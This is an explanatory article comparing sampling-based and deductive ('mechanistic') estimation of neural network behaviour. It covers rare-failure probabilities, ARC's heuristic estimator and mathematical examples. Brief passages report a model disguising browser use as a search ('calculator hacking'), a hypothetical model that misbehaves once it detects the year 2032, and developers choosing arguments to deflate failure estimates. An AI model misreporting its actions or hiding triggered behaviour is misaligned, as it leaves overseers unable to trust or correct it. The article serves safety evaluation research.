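# Deductive and inductive estimation of neural network behaviour

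## Measuring a network's behaviour over all its inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing programs all run on such functions, with software converting the text, picture or board position into numbers first. People often want to know how a network behaves over a whole population of inputs, such as how often its answer is right, how large its errors are on average, or how likely a harmful output is. There are nearly always too many inputs to go through one by one, so people estimate. They can do this inductively, by running the network on some inputs and assuming that the others resemble them, or deductively, by using the network's structure to work out what its internal arithmetic does to the whole population at once. Inductive estimation is standard practice in machine learning.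 Deductive estimation is a small and recent line of research, and the main question about it is when, if ever, it works better than induction.

### The network and the average

Most of the deductive work studies the simplest design, the feedforward network or multilayer perceptron (MLP). It consists of layers of units, and each unit holds one number. To find a unit's number, the computer multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed simple function, the activation function, to the total. The results are the layer's activations, which serve as inputs to the next layer. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has weights 0.5 and 3 and bias 1. On the inputs 2 and 1,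 its total is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so it outputs 5. On the inputs 2 and −1, its total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0.

With the weights of each layer collected in a matrix W, and φ standing for the activation function applied to every unit, a network with two hidden layers and no biases is

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this form with any number of layers. Training adjusts the entries of the matrices. Without the activation function φ, the three matrices would multiply into one, and the average output would be that matrix applied to the average input. With φ, the average output generally can't be computed this way. For example, if x follows a standard bell curve, its average is 0 and ReLU(0) is 0, but the average of ReLU(x) is about 0.40, because ReLU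 sets negative values to 0 and leaves positive values unchanged.

Averaging a network's behaviour over its inputs requires an input distribution, D, which assigns a probability to every possible input. In theoretical work, D is often a standard Gaussian, where each coordinate of the input x is drawn independently from the same bell curve. For a chatbot, D might be the mix of conversations that users start in a given month. The target is E[f(x)], the expected value of some number f(x) when x is drawn from D.

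Most familiar measures of a network fit this template. If f(x) is the loss, a score for how far the output is from the right answer, then E[f(x)] is the average loss, which training tries to reduce. If f(x) is 1 where the network answers correctly and 0 elsewhere, E[f(x)] is its accuracy. If C is a test that returns 1 when an output is bad and 0 when it is acceptable, E[C(M(x))] is the probability of a bad output. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton use this last form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), and call the problem "low probability estimation" when the probability is very small.

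Real systems add two complications. First, a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many replies. The simplest remedy is to count the random numbers as part of x. This randomness can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely word and gave one reply per request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% got at least one. Second, C is often another AI model acting as a grader, and it makes mistakes. Any estimate of E[C(M(x))] is then an estimate of how often the grader flags a reply, mistakes included.

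### Sampling and its error

The usual way to estimate E[f(x)] is to draw N inputs at random from D, run the network on each, and average the results. This is called sampling, or the Monte Carlo method. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions the estimates average to the true value.

The size of the error follows in two lines. Write σ² for the variance of f(x), its average squared distance from its mean. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of N draws has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

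mean squared error = σ²/N.

A typical error is therefore σ/√N, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. For the one-unit network ReLU(x) with a standard Gaussian input, σ is about 0.58. A hundred samples estimate the true mean of 0.399 with a typical error of 0.058, and ten thousand samples reduce it to 0.006. Researchers who compare methods often divide the mean squared error by σ² to get the variance-normalised error. With N samples, this error is exactly 1/N for every network.

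The formula contains neither the number of weights nor the number of input coordinates. By contrast, a grid over the input space with ten points along each of 256 coordinates would need 10²⁵⁶ runs. When sampling, the network's size affects the total computation only by changing how much each run needs. A layer of n units feeding another layer of n units needs n² multiplications, so for a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues estimate that sampling takes about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε².

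Sampling also requires no access to the weights, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model through the same interface as any customer. It doesn't require a formula for D either, only a supply of draws. OpenAI has used it on ChatGPT conversations, whose distribution nobody can write down as an equation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took stored conversations, removed the last reply, had a newer model write a fresh one, and counted how often a grader flagged the result. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations. After release they counted again on live traffic, and according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Any alternative has to be judged against sampling, which is easy to set up and well understood.

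### Rare events

The law σ²/N bounds the absolute error. For a small probability, the relative error matters more, because an estimate of zero, give or take one in a thousand, doesn't show whether a failure happens once in ten thousand runs or once in a billion.

Suppose the bad output has probability p. Then f(x) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), and for small p the typical error of N samples is close to √(p/N). Requiring this to be a fraction r of p gives

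N ≈ 1/(p r²).

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, and a failure occurs on average once every 1/p runs. If p is one in a million, the estimate therefore needs about 100 million runs.

Often the tester sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN), which drops below 5% once pN passes 3. So N runs without a failure support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that p is below about 3/N.

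| Failure rate p | Runs to estimate p within 10% | Clean runs needed to put the rate below p (95% confidence) | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

OpenAI's simulations have this limit too, at about the expected point. The company does not count on them to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.) When a behaviour is too rare for the sample size, the sample average is almost always exactly zero, and, as Wu and Hilton point out, one cannot tell from a zero whether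 the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. That seems a little pessimistic for probabilities near 10⁻⁵ in a small model, where ten million runs are feasible, but not for those near 10⁻⁹. Refined forms of sampling, such as deliberately drawing from the region where failures are common and then correcting for the bias, can reduce the number of samples needed, sometimes greatly.

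How much a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ matters depends on how many times the system runs and how bad the failure is. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion users each sent one query a day, a failure with probability 10⁻⁹ per query would happen once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%, on any given day and above 99.9% over a week. Measuring the failure rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take a hundred days of the whole service's traffic.

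Tests cover far fewer queries than a deployed model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. Even if 1,000 test prompts are a fair sample of real traffic, a model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If it receives a billion queries a day, that means three million daily failures. One rude or muddled reply in a billion is tolerable, so the argument for caring about tiny probabilities rests on failures so severe that a single one would be a disaster, such as working instructions for a weapon that a user then follows.

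### The distribution behind the guarantee

The results above apply only to the distribution the samples came from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat a failure probability as a property of a model and a stated distribution of prompts together, and their estimates for the same model changed substantially when they changed the prompts. Taking more samples from one distribution makes the estimate more precise for that distribution but does not make it accurate for another. In the OpenAI study, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in live traffic was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the gap to differences between the simulated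 environment and the real one.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, illustrates this concern with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts with convincing signs of that date are extremely rare in any test run today, so the failure has a tiny probability under the test distribution, but it would be common in 2032. On this view, a tiny p is worth measuring even if a single failure is harmless, because it may be the only sign of a much larger problem on today's inputs. The argument works only if the test distribution D gives such prompts some probability, however small. If D contains none, p is zero, and even a perfect estimate by any method, including a deductive one, would give no warning.

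### Reading the answer off the weights

If a network is small enough, its behaviour over all inputs can be calculated directly from its weights. Gabriel Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), gives the example of the one-unit network ReLU(x − 10) with a standard Gaussian input. Its output is positive only when x exceeds 10, which has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Someone sampling inputs would need on the order of 10²³ draws to see a nonzero output, and until then could not tell this network from one that always outputs zero. Anyone who knows the weight of 1 and the bias of −10 can calculate the probability from the standard formula for the tail of a Gaussian, without running the network.

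Networks with several wide layers have no such formula, so researchers are looking for approximations that keep some of its advantage. Wu calls the approach "deductive estimation" and traces it to a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The paper came out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems act as their developers intend and has done most of the work on the approach since. Rare disasters are a large part of ARC's motivation. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out its ways to estimate their probability without running the network on specific inputs. ARC's more recent writing, including *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 statement of its research programme, calls the same idea "mechanistic".

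In exchange, the approach needs the weights, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and a mathematical description of D, which Wu and colleagues think is realistic for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. The σ²/N law also no longer applies, and Wu concedes that a deductive estimate will often have no provable error bound.

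## Two ways to estimate without a proof

An average over samples is not a proof, and neither is a deductive estimate that comes without an error bound. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, doubt that researchers can expect formal proofs even for very simple properties of very small networks. That leaves heuristic reasoning, meaning arguments that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Wu distinguishes two main kinds:

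- Deductive reasoning appeals directly to structural properties of an expression in order to infer its other properties.
- Inductive reasoning observes a property in a small set of expressions and generalises it to a broader class of similar ones.

An "expression" here is any formally defined quantity, such as the number of primes below 1,000, the output of a given program, or a network's average loss once the weights and input distribution are fixed. By these definitions, sampling is inductive, and the earlier calculation for ReLU(x − 10) was deductive.

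Wu concedes that the definitions are vague, because nobody has a formal theory of heuristic reasoning, and that some arguments may fit neither definition. A possible example is the reasoning of a mathematician who distrusts a theorem because it contains the constant 3.14158, which looks as though it should be π.

Proof by mathematical induction is deductive, despite its name. *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* (Lange, 2009) contrasts it with an inductive argument about sums of cubes. The sums 1, 1 + 8 and 1 + 8 + 27 are all perfect squares, so perhaps the sum of the first n cubes always is. A proof by mathematical induction checks that the sum equals [n(n + 1)/2]² at n = 1, then shows that if this formula holds for k, adding (k + 1)³ gives [(k + 1)(k + 2)/2]², the formula for k + 1. The algebra covers every k, so the proof does not assume that large numbers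 behave like small ones.

Logicians call an argument deductive only if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Wu uses the term more broadly, so the steps need not be valid. An ordinary constructive proof is the special case in which every step is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* uses the logicians' sense, in which a rough structural estimate and a sample average are both "non-deductive". The structural estimate is deductive in Wu's sense.

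### Which way the reasoning runs

Christiano and colleagues explain the difference with a Boolean circuit, a simpler relative of a neural network. Every wire in the circuit carries a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. The circuit C takes a string of bits z and returns one bit, and the aim is to estimate P(C), the probability that it returns 1 on a uniformly random input. The relevant facts form a chain:

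definition of C → facts about C → outputs C(z₁), C(z₂), C(z₃), …

The arrows stand for logical dependence, not order in time. Suppose the wiring implies that C returns 1 only when 20 unrelated intermediate wires, each equally likely to carry 0 or 1, all carry 1. A deductive estimator reasons in the direction of the arrows, deriving this fact from the wiring and then estimating P(C) ≈ 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

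Someone who samples the same circuit, C, might run it on 1,000 random inputs and get 1,000 zeros. They then infer, usually without saying so, that some unidentified property of C makes it return 0, and predict more zeros on untried inputs. The first inference goes from outputs back to a cause, and the second goes from that cause forward to new outputs.

Christiano and colleagues liken the forward part to computing a prior and the backward part to updating it on data with Bayes' rule. They expect realistic reasoning to need both, but isolate the forward part mainly because researchers have done much less to formalise it and because it seems more likely to follow simple general rules. They don't argue that it is more trustworthy. A large sample can easily outweigh any prior, so if a deductive estimate disagrees with many random samples, we should usually trust the samples.

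### The presumption of independence

An estimator that follows the arrows through a large circuit or network meets quantities that depend on one another in ways too complicated to calculate. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs of units and about 2.8 million triples, and the dependence within any of these might matter in later layers. The estimator has to make assumptions about the dependences it does not compute.

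The usual assumption is the presumption of independence. If P(A) and P(B) are known but nothing is known about how A and B are related, the estimate for both happening is P(A)P(B). For numerical quantities, the default is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which treats X and Y as uncorrelated. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), also treats the default as provisional, holding only until someone presents an argument to the contrary. The argument for the default is that some guess is needed, and without further information there is no reason to prefer a positive correlation to a negative one. Number theorists have long used the same assumption to predict how common twin primes are. The mathematician Terence Tao stated it as a general rule in 2012. He added that where there is one obvious correlation and no others are suspected, the events should be treated as independent after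 accounting for the cause of that correlation.

Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption to a small circuit with three inputs, which can be written as follows:

s = z₁ XOR z₃

a = (z₁ OR z₂) AND s

b = (z₂ OR z₃) AND s

C = a XOR b

Each input is 1 with probability 1/2. If the inputs to every gate are independent, each OR gate is 1 with probability 3/4 and s with probability 1/2, so a and b are each 1 with probability 3/8. The estimated probability that the output is 1 is then 2 × (3/8) × (5/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because C returns 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). The figures for a and b are correct, so the whole error comes from the last gate. Because a and b share the input s, they tend to be 1 together. They are both 1 with probability 2/8, whereas independence implies 9/64. Given the correct joint probability, the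 estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is exact.

An error from the presumption can matter even when it is tiny in absolute terms. In another example from the same paper, 15 frictionless billiard balls start in the left half of a table and move in random directions, and the task is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. An exact answer requires a distribution over 60 numbers, four for each ball. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to a distribution over four numbers and gives an answer extremely close to 50%. The method would take no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules. But it misses the small chance that every ball is moving almost parallel to the dividing line and none crosses it. The true excess over 50% therefore shrinks roughly as 1/t¹⁵ with time t, while the estimated excess shrinks exponentially. After a long time, the estimate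 of the probability is right to many decimal places, but the estimate of the excess is too small by an enormous factor. The probability of a rare network failure may be like this excess, so small that a tiny absolute error is a large relative one.

### A universal estimator

People who use the presumption of independence rely on judgement to decide which correlations matter. Christiano and colleagues want to replace that judgement with an algorithm, now usually written

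G(X | π₁, …, πₙ).

G is a hypothetical efficient program that takes a formal expression X and a set of formal arguments π₁ to πₙ, and returns a best guess at the value of X given those arguments. Wu also calls the arguments "explanations", especially when the value of X would otherwise be surprising, such as when a network has a much lower loss than random weights would give.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give a simple example: estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. Given an argument that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. Given another that the sixth digit of √102 is 4, it returns to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate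 equals the true sum, 78.

Y is a fixed number, so its expected value describes a state of knowledge about it, as when someone gives a 50% chance of heads to a coin that has already landed out of sight. A network's average loss is also fixed, and G's estimate of it would reflect only the facts about the weights that the arguments contain.

The model for G is a proof checker, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Neither program has to find the arguments itself, which may be much harder than evaluating them. A checker, however, gives no opinion until it receives a valid proof, whereas G always returns a number, even with no arguments at all. And one valid proof settles a question, while heuristic arguments can pull in different directions, so G has to combine them. Christiano and colleagues proposed six requirements in 2022.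 With Π standing for the set of arguments, they are:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: a proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps G's estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments: an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
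- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- Presumption of independence: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) G(Y | Π).

The fourth and sixth are informal, since "no bearing" and "no reason" have no exact definition yet, but the list still rules out some simple candidates. One is the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. Suppose all anyone can prove about A and B is that each is either 0 or 1. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule estimates each at 1/2, and these estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products must be 1, so their sum is provably 1 and the rule estimates it at 1, which violates linearity.

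The paper's own best candidate fails too. It computes the correlations that the arguments tell it to track and sets the others to zero. Take three quantities X, Y and Z with mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have correlation 0.9, Y and Z have correlation 0.9, and nobody has computed the correlation of X with Z. Setting it to zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. The better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. When the missing information concerns higher-order interactions, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in running time. They knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. Wu treats G as an aspiration and works with estimators built for particular kinds of network.

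### Misleading arguments

The analogy with a proof checker fails because G is not sound in the way a checker can be. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. But even a true argument can make G's estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

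Such accidents are bad luck when the arguments are chosen honestly, but someone who picks arguments to mislead can make the estimate far less accurate. For example, the sum of a million unrelated terms, each +1 or −1, is typically within a thousand or so of zero. If someone computes every term and submits only the positive ones, G's estimate rises to about 500,000, even though every submitted argument is correct.

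Letting an opponent submit arguments for the other side doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite series in which each term is a weight multiplied by +2 with probability 1/3 or by −1 with probability 2/3. The series has a finite sum, but the weights shrink so slowly that the estimate grows without limit when two debaters take turns, because the one arguing for a higher value reveals a +2 each time and the other reveals only a −1. Even a proof that the true value lies between two bounds doesn't guarantee that the estimates will converge.

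A good reasoner would discount evidence from a biased source, but G can't, because it has no information about how anyone chose its arguments. Christiano and colleagues think the worst cases may be confined to badly behaved quantities, and that G's output is still a reasonable belief when nobody has chosen the arguments to sway the estimate. That condition could be hard to meet in safety testing, where a developer may want a low estimate of the failure rate.

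### Errors that G should not be able to predict

The six requirements don't determine how G should behave, so the 2024 paper looked for another. Its starting point was that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them in advance. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations expresses a similar idea: a person's best guess at their own future best guess is their current one. The corresponding requirement for G is

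G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π′ is a subset of Π.

In the digits example, G with no arguments should estimate that its answer after learning the first digit will be 90. This requirement is appealing but hard to use. A program could satisfy it by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, and the requirement gives no direct guidance about simpler expressions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version called accuracy, which replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over a known distribution of expressions. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its error is uncorrelated with X:

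E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error, 2c₁, is correlated with c₁, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ corrects it. In general, linear regression finds the combination of predictors that is accurate with respect to each of them.

Two test problems led ARC to reject accuracy as the right condition. One was to estimate the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables can be paired in about 650 million ways. Natural predictors are partial sums that are easy to compute. Combining these predictors accurately by linear regression is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary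 logic puzzle. Nobody expects a fast algorithm for that task. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that non-linear combinations are intractable too. They found efficient methods for approximate accuracy only under extra assumptions.

The other problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix. To compute the permanent, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and add up the products for every possible choice. The row sums, the column sums and the total of all entries each give a quick estimate. Combining the three by regression can satisfy the accuracy conditions, but the result is sometimes negative for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. A more natural combination multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the estimate from the total. It avoids these negative values but doesn't satisfy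 the accuracy conditions. The conditions therefore don't fully capture the original idea, and how to state it properly remains open.

### Does deduction show why?

Supporters of deductive estimation often say that it shows why a quantity has its value, while sampling shows only that it does. Christiano and colleagues grant that 1,000 random inputs on which C always returns 1 are more convincing than a heuristic argument that P(C) is close to 1, because overlooked correlations cannot invalidate the samples. But they object that the samples don't explain what structure is responsible for the result. Their best evidence concerns obfuscation, which scrambles a circuit so that nobody can read its workings but it still computes the same function. Sampling gives the same estimate before and after scrambling, whereas an efficient proof that C always returns 1 must first deal with the scrambling.

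This supports a modest version of the claim, that deduction has to use internal structure and sampling does not. The stronger version, that a deduction explains its conclusion, conflicts with a distinction mathematicians have long made between proofs that explain a result and proofs that only establish it, which D'Alessandro describes in *Explanation in Mathematics*. Both kinds are deductive, so deduction alone isn't enough to explain a result.

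Philosophers also disagree about which proofs belong in which group, and proof by mathematical induction is a prominent test case. Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown think such proofs explain their theorems, while Gila Hanna and Mark Steiner think they generally don't. Lange agrees with Hanna and Steiner, arguing that the opposing view makes explanation circular. If the usual proof explained its theorem, the case n = 1 would help to explain the case n = 5. But one can generally prove the same theorem by starting at 5 and working both up and down, and if that proof explained the theorem, the case n = 5 would help to explain the case n = 1. Explanations can't be circular, and the two proofs differ only in where they start, so Lange concludes that neither explains. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, reject an argument for this negative view and defend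 a qualified version of the view that inductive proofs explain. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, replies to Lange that the two proofs present the same explanation, which would remove the circularity.

There is more agreement about brute-force calculation, which Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange’s theory of explanation* gives as the typical proof that fails to show why a theorem holds. Checking a circuit on every possible input is a calculation of this kind. Christiano and colleagues accept that it is a valid deduction, and even call it an explanation, but a bad one. If a circuit with 20 inputs always returns 1, the check takes about a million steps, each of which seems to come out right by coincidence, so the result is as surprising after the check as before. They suggest scoring an argument π for a statement φ roughly as

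log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the argument's length. A good explanation makes the statement likely and is short. They consider this exact formula unreasonable, because length is only a crude measure of how many coincidences an argument contains, but they have no better one.

On this view, how well a deductive estimate explains a network's behaviour depends on how much it compresses. An accurate estimate that tracks only a few correlations shows something about how the network works, whereas one that needs as many steps as there are inputs does not, although it is equally deductive. Sampling can also provide some information about causes if the experimenter intervenes. For example, if the experimenter switches off one unit, samples again and finds that the network's errors disappear, this is inductive evidence that the unit contributed to them.

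## How the two kinds of reasoning have fared in mathematics

Mathematicians have long used both deductive and inductive reasoning to estimate answers to questions they could not yet settle, and in many cases somebody later found the exact answer. These cases show how accurate the estimates were and where the errors came from.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 8,169 pairs below a million. To estimate this number without listing any primes, Wu starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/log N, where log is the natural logarithm. If whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 2 is prime, there should be about N/(log N)² pairs. For N = 10⁶ this gives 5,239, which is 36% too low.

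The same reasoning predicts 5,239 pairs of primes that differ by 1, although the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So the estimate needs to take divisibility into account. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so the estimate should double. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For n and n + 2, this happens only when n leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate should then fall by a factor of 3/4. For any odd prime p, the correction is

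(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

The product of all the corrections, including the 2, is about 1.3203. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this constant in 1923.

The estimate also uses 1/log N throughout, which undercounts primes because they are more common among smaller numbers, about 1 in 7 near a thousand and 1 in 14 near a million. Adding up 1/(log n)² over every n below N corrects this.

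| Structure included | Estimate with density 1/log N | Estimate with density 1/log n |
|---|---|---|
| Density only | 5,239 | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 10,478 | 12,494 |
| … and by 3 | 7,859 | 9,370 |
| … and by 5 | 7,368 | 8,785 |
| … and by 7 | 7,163 | 8,541 |
| … and by all other primes | 6,917 | 8,248 |

With both improvements, the estimate is within 1% of 8,169. With the cruder density, the estimate is 7,859 after the correction for 3, only 4% off, and each further correction makes it worse. The later corrections are sound, but they remove an overestimate from the missing primes that had been cancelling an underestimate from the density. Someone who stopped at 7,859 and compared it with the true count might have concluded that the reasoning was nearly complete.

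The estimate grows without limit as N grows, which is the main reason to believe the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians have only proved similar results for larger gaps. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and by 2014 other mathematicians had reduced this to 246. According to the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), around the start of September 2026 Julia Stadlmann reached 240 without AI, and two AI companies then announced 212 and 186. Weijie Su of OpenAI, who obtained the bound of 186, told China Science Daily that he still considered the conjecture far from solved (韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*). One obstacle is that the sieve methods behind these bounds cannot easily distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number.

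### Sudoku grids

A completed Sudoku grid is a 9 × 9 array of digits from 1 to 9 in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. Bertram Felgenhauer and Frazer Jarvis calculated in 2005 that there are about 6.671 × 10²¹ such grids.

There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the 81 cells with no rules at all. Nine random digits are all different with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.00094. Treating the 27 rules (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) as independent, Wu gets

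9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Any newspaper with a solved Sudoku in it refutes this estimate, but the solved grid does not show what went wrong.

Wu's second estimate starts with the (9!)⁹ grids in which every box contains each digit once. Each row of such a grid consists of three triples, and each triple can be any of 504 ordered choices of three different digits. Of the 504³ possible rows, 9! contain every digit once, a proportion of about 0.0028. Multiplying (9!)⁹ by this proportion once for each of the nine rows and nine columns, as if they were independent, gives about 15,218 valid grids, which is too low by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

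Much of the remaining error comes from one dependence. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, once per box. If the top two rows each contain every digit once, the third row must too, yet the estimate still multiplies by 0.0028 for the third row. The grid has three horizontal bands of boxes and three vertical stacks, so the estimate includes this unnecessary factor six times. Removing all six raises the estimate to about 2.9 × 10¹⁹.

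The top two rows of a band also depend on each other, and an exact count deals with this. Fill the first box in one of 9! ways, and suppose its rows are 123, 456 and 789. The top row of the second box may take all three of its digits from one of the other rows, in 2 ways, which forces the division of digits among all the remaining rows. Or it may take two digits from one row and one from the other, in 18 ways, each of which leaves 3 ways to divide the rest. That makes 2 + 18 × 3 = 56 divisions. The six triples in the second and third boxes can each appear in 6 orders, so a band has

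9! × 56 × 6⁶ = 948,109,639,680

valid fillings. Given correct boxes, the rows of a band are therefore all valid with probability 56 × 6⁶/(9!)², or about 0.0000198. The same holds for the columns of a stack. The only remaining presumption is that, once the boxes are correct, valid rows make valid columns neither more nor less likely. The estimate becomes

(9!)⁹ × (0.0000198)⁶ ≈ 6.657 × 10²¹,

only 0.2% below the exact number.

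That accuracy is partly luck. For 4 × 4 Sudokus with 2 × 2 boxes, the same method gives an estimate of 256 grids, which is 11% below the true number, 288.

### Patterns that held for a long time

Wu illustrates inductive evidence in mathematics with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so perhaps it always holds. It was unproved when Wu wrote in 2025.

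The even numbers tested, up to 4 × 10¹⁸, are all at the small end of an infinite range, and the better reason for confidence about larger numbers is deductive. An even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ should be the sum of two primes in more than 10¹⁵ ways, by the kind of calculation used for twin primes, whereas a counterexample would have no such sums. If the primes are anything like random, the chance of a counterexample is negligible, and it shrinks so quickly that the total chance over all larger even numbers is negligible too. The deductive argument is weakest for small numbers, which are the sum of two primes in only a few ways, but computers have already checked those.

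Other patterns held in many cases but turned out to be false. In 1919 George Pólya studied the Liouville function, λ(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. Let L(x) be the sum λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(x). Pólya found that L(x) was never positive for x from 2 to about 1,500, and conjectured that it never would be. C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the first failure is at x = 906,150,257.

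Franz Mertens made a similar conjecture in 1897 about the Möbius function, μ(n), which equals λ(n) unless a prime divides n more than once, in which case it is 0. He conjectured that the sum M(x) = μ(1) + … + μ(x) lies between −√x and √x for every x above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample. Greg Hurst later computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and found no counterexample.

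An even longer-lasting pattern concerns the logarithmic integral, li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x by adding up the density 1/log t. At a million it gives 78,628, slightly more than the true 78,498. It is also too high in every table of primes computed so far. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that the prime count overtakes li(x) infinitely often. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found in 2000 that this happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is far too large for a direct count.

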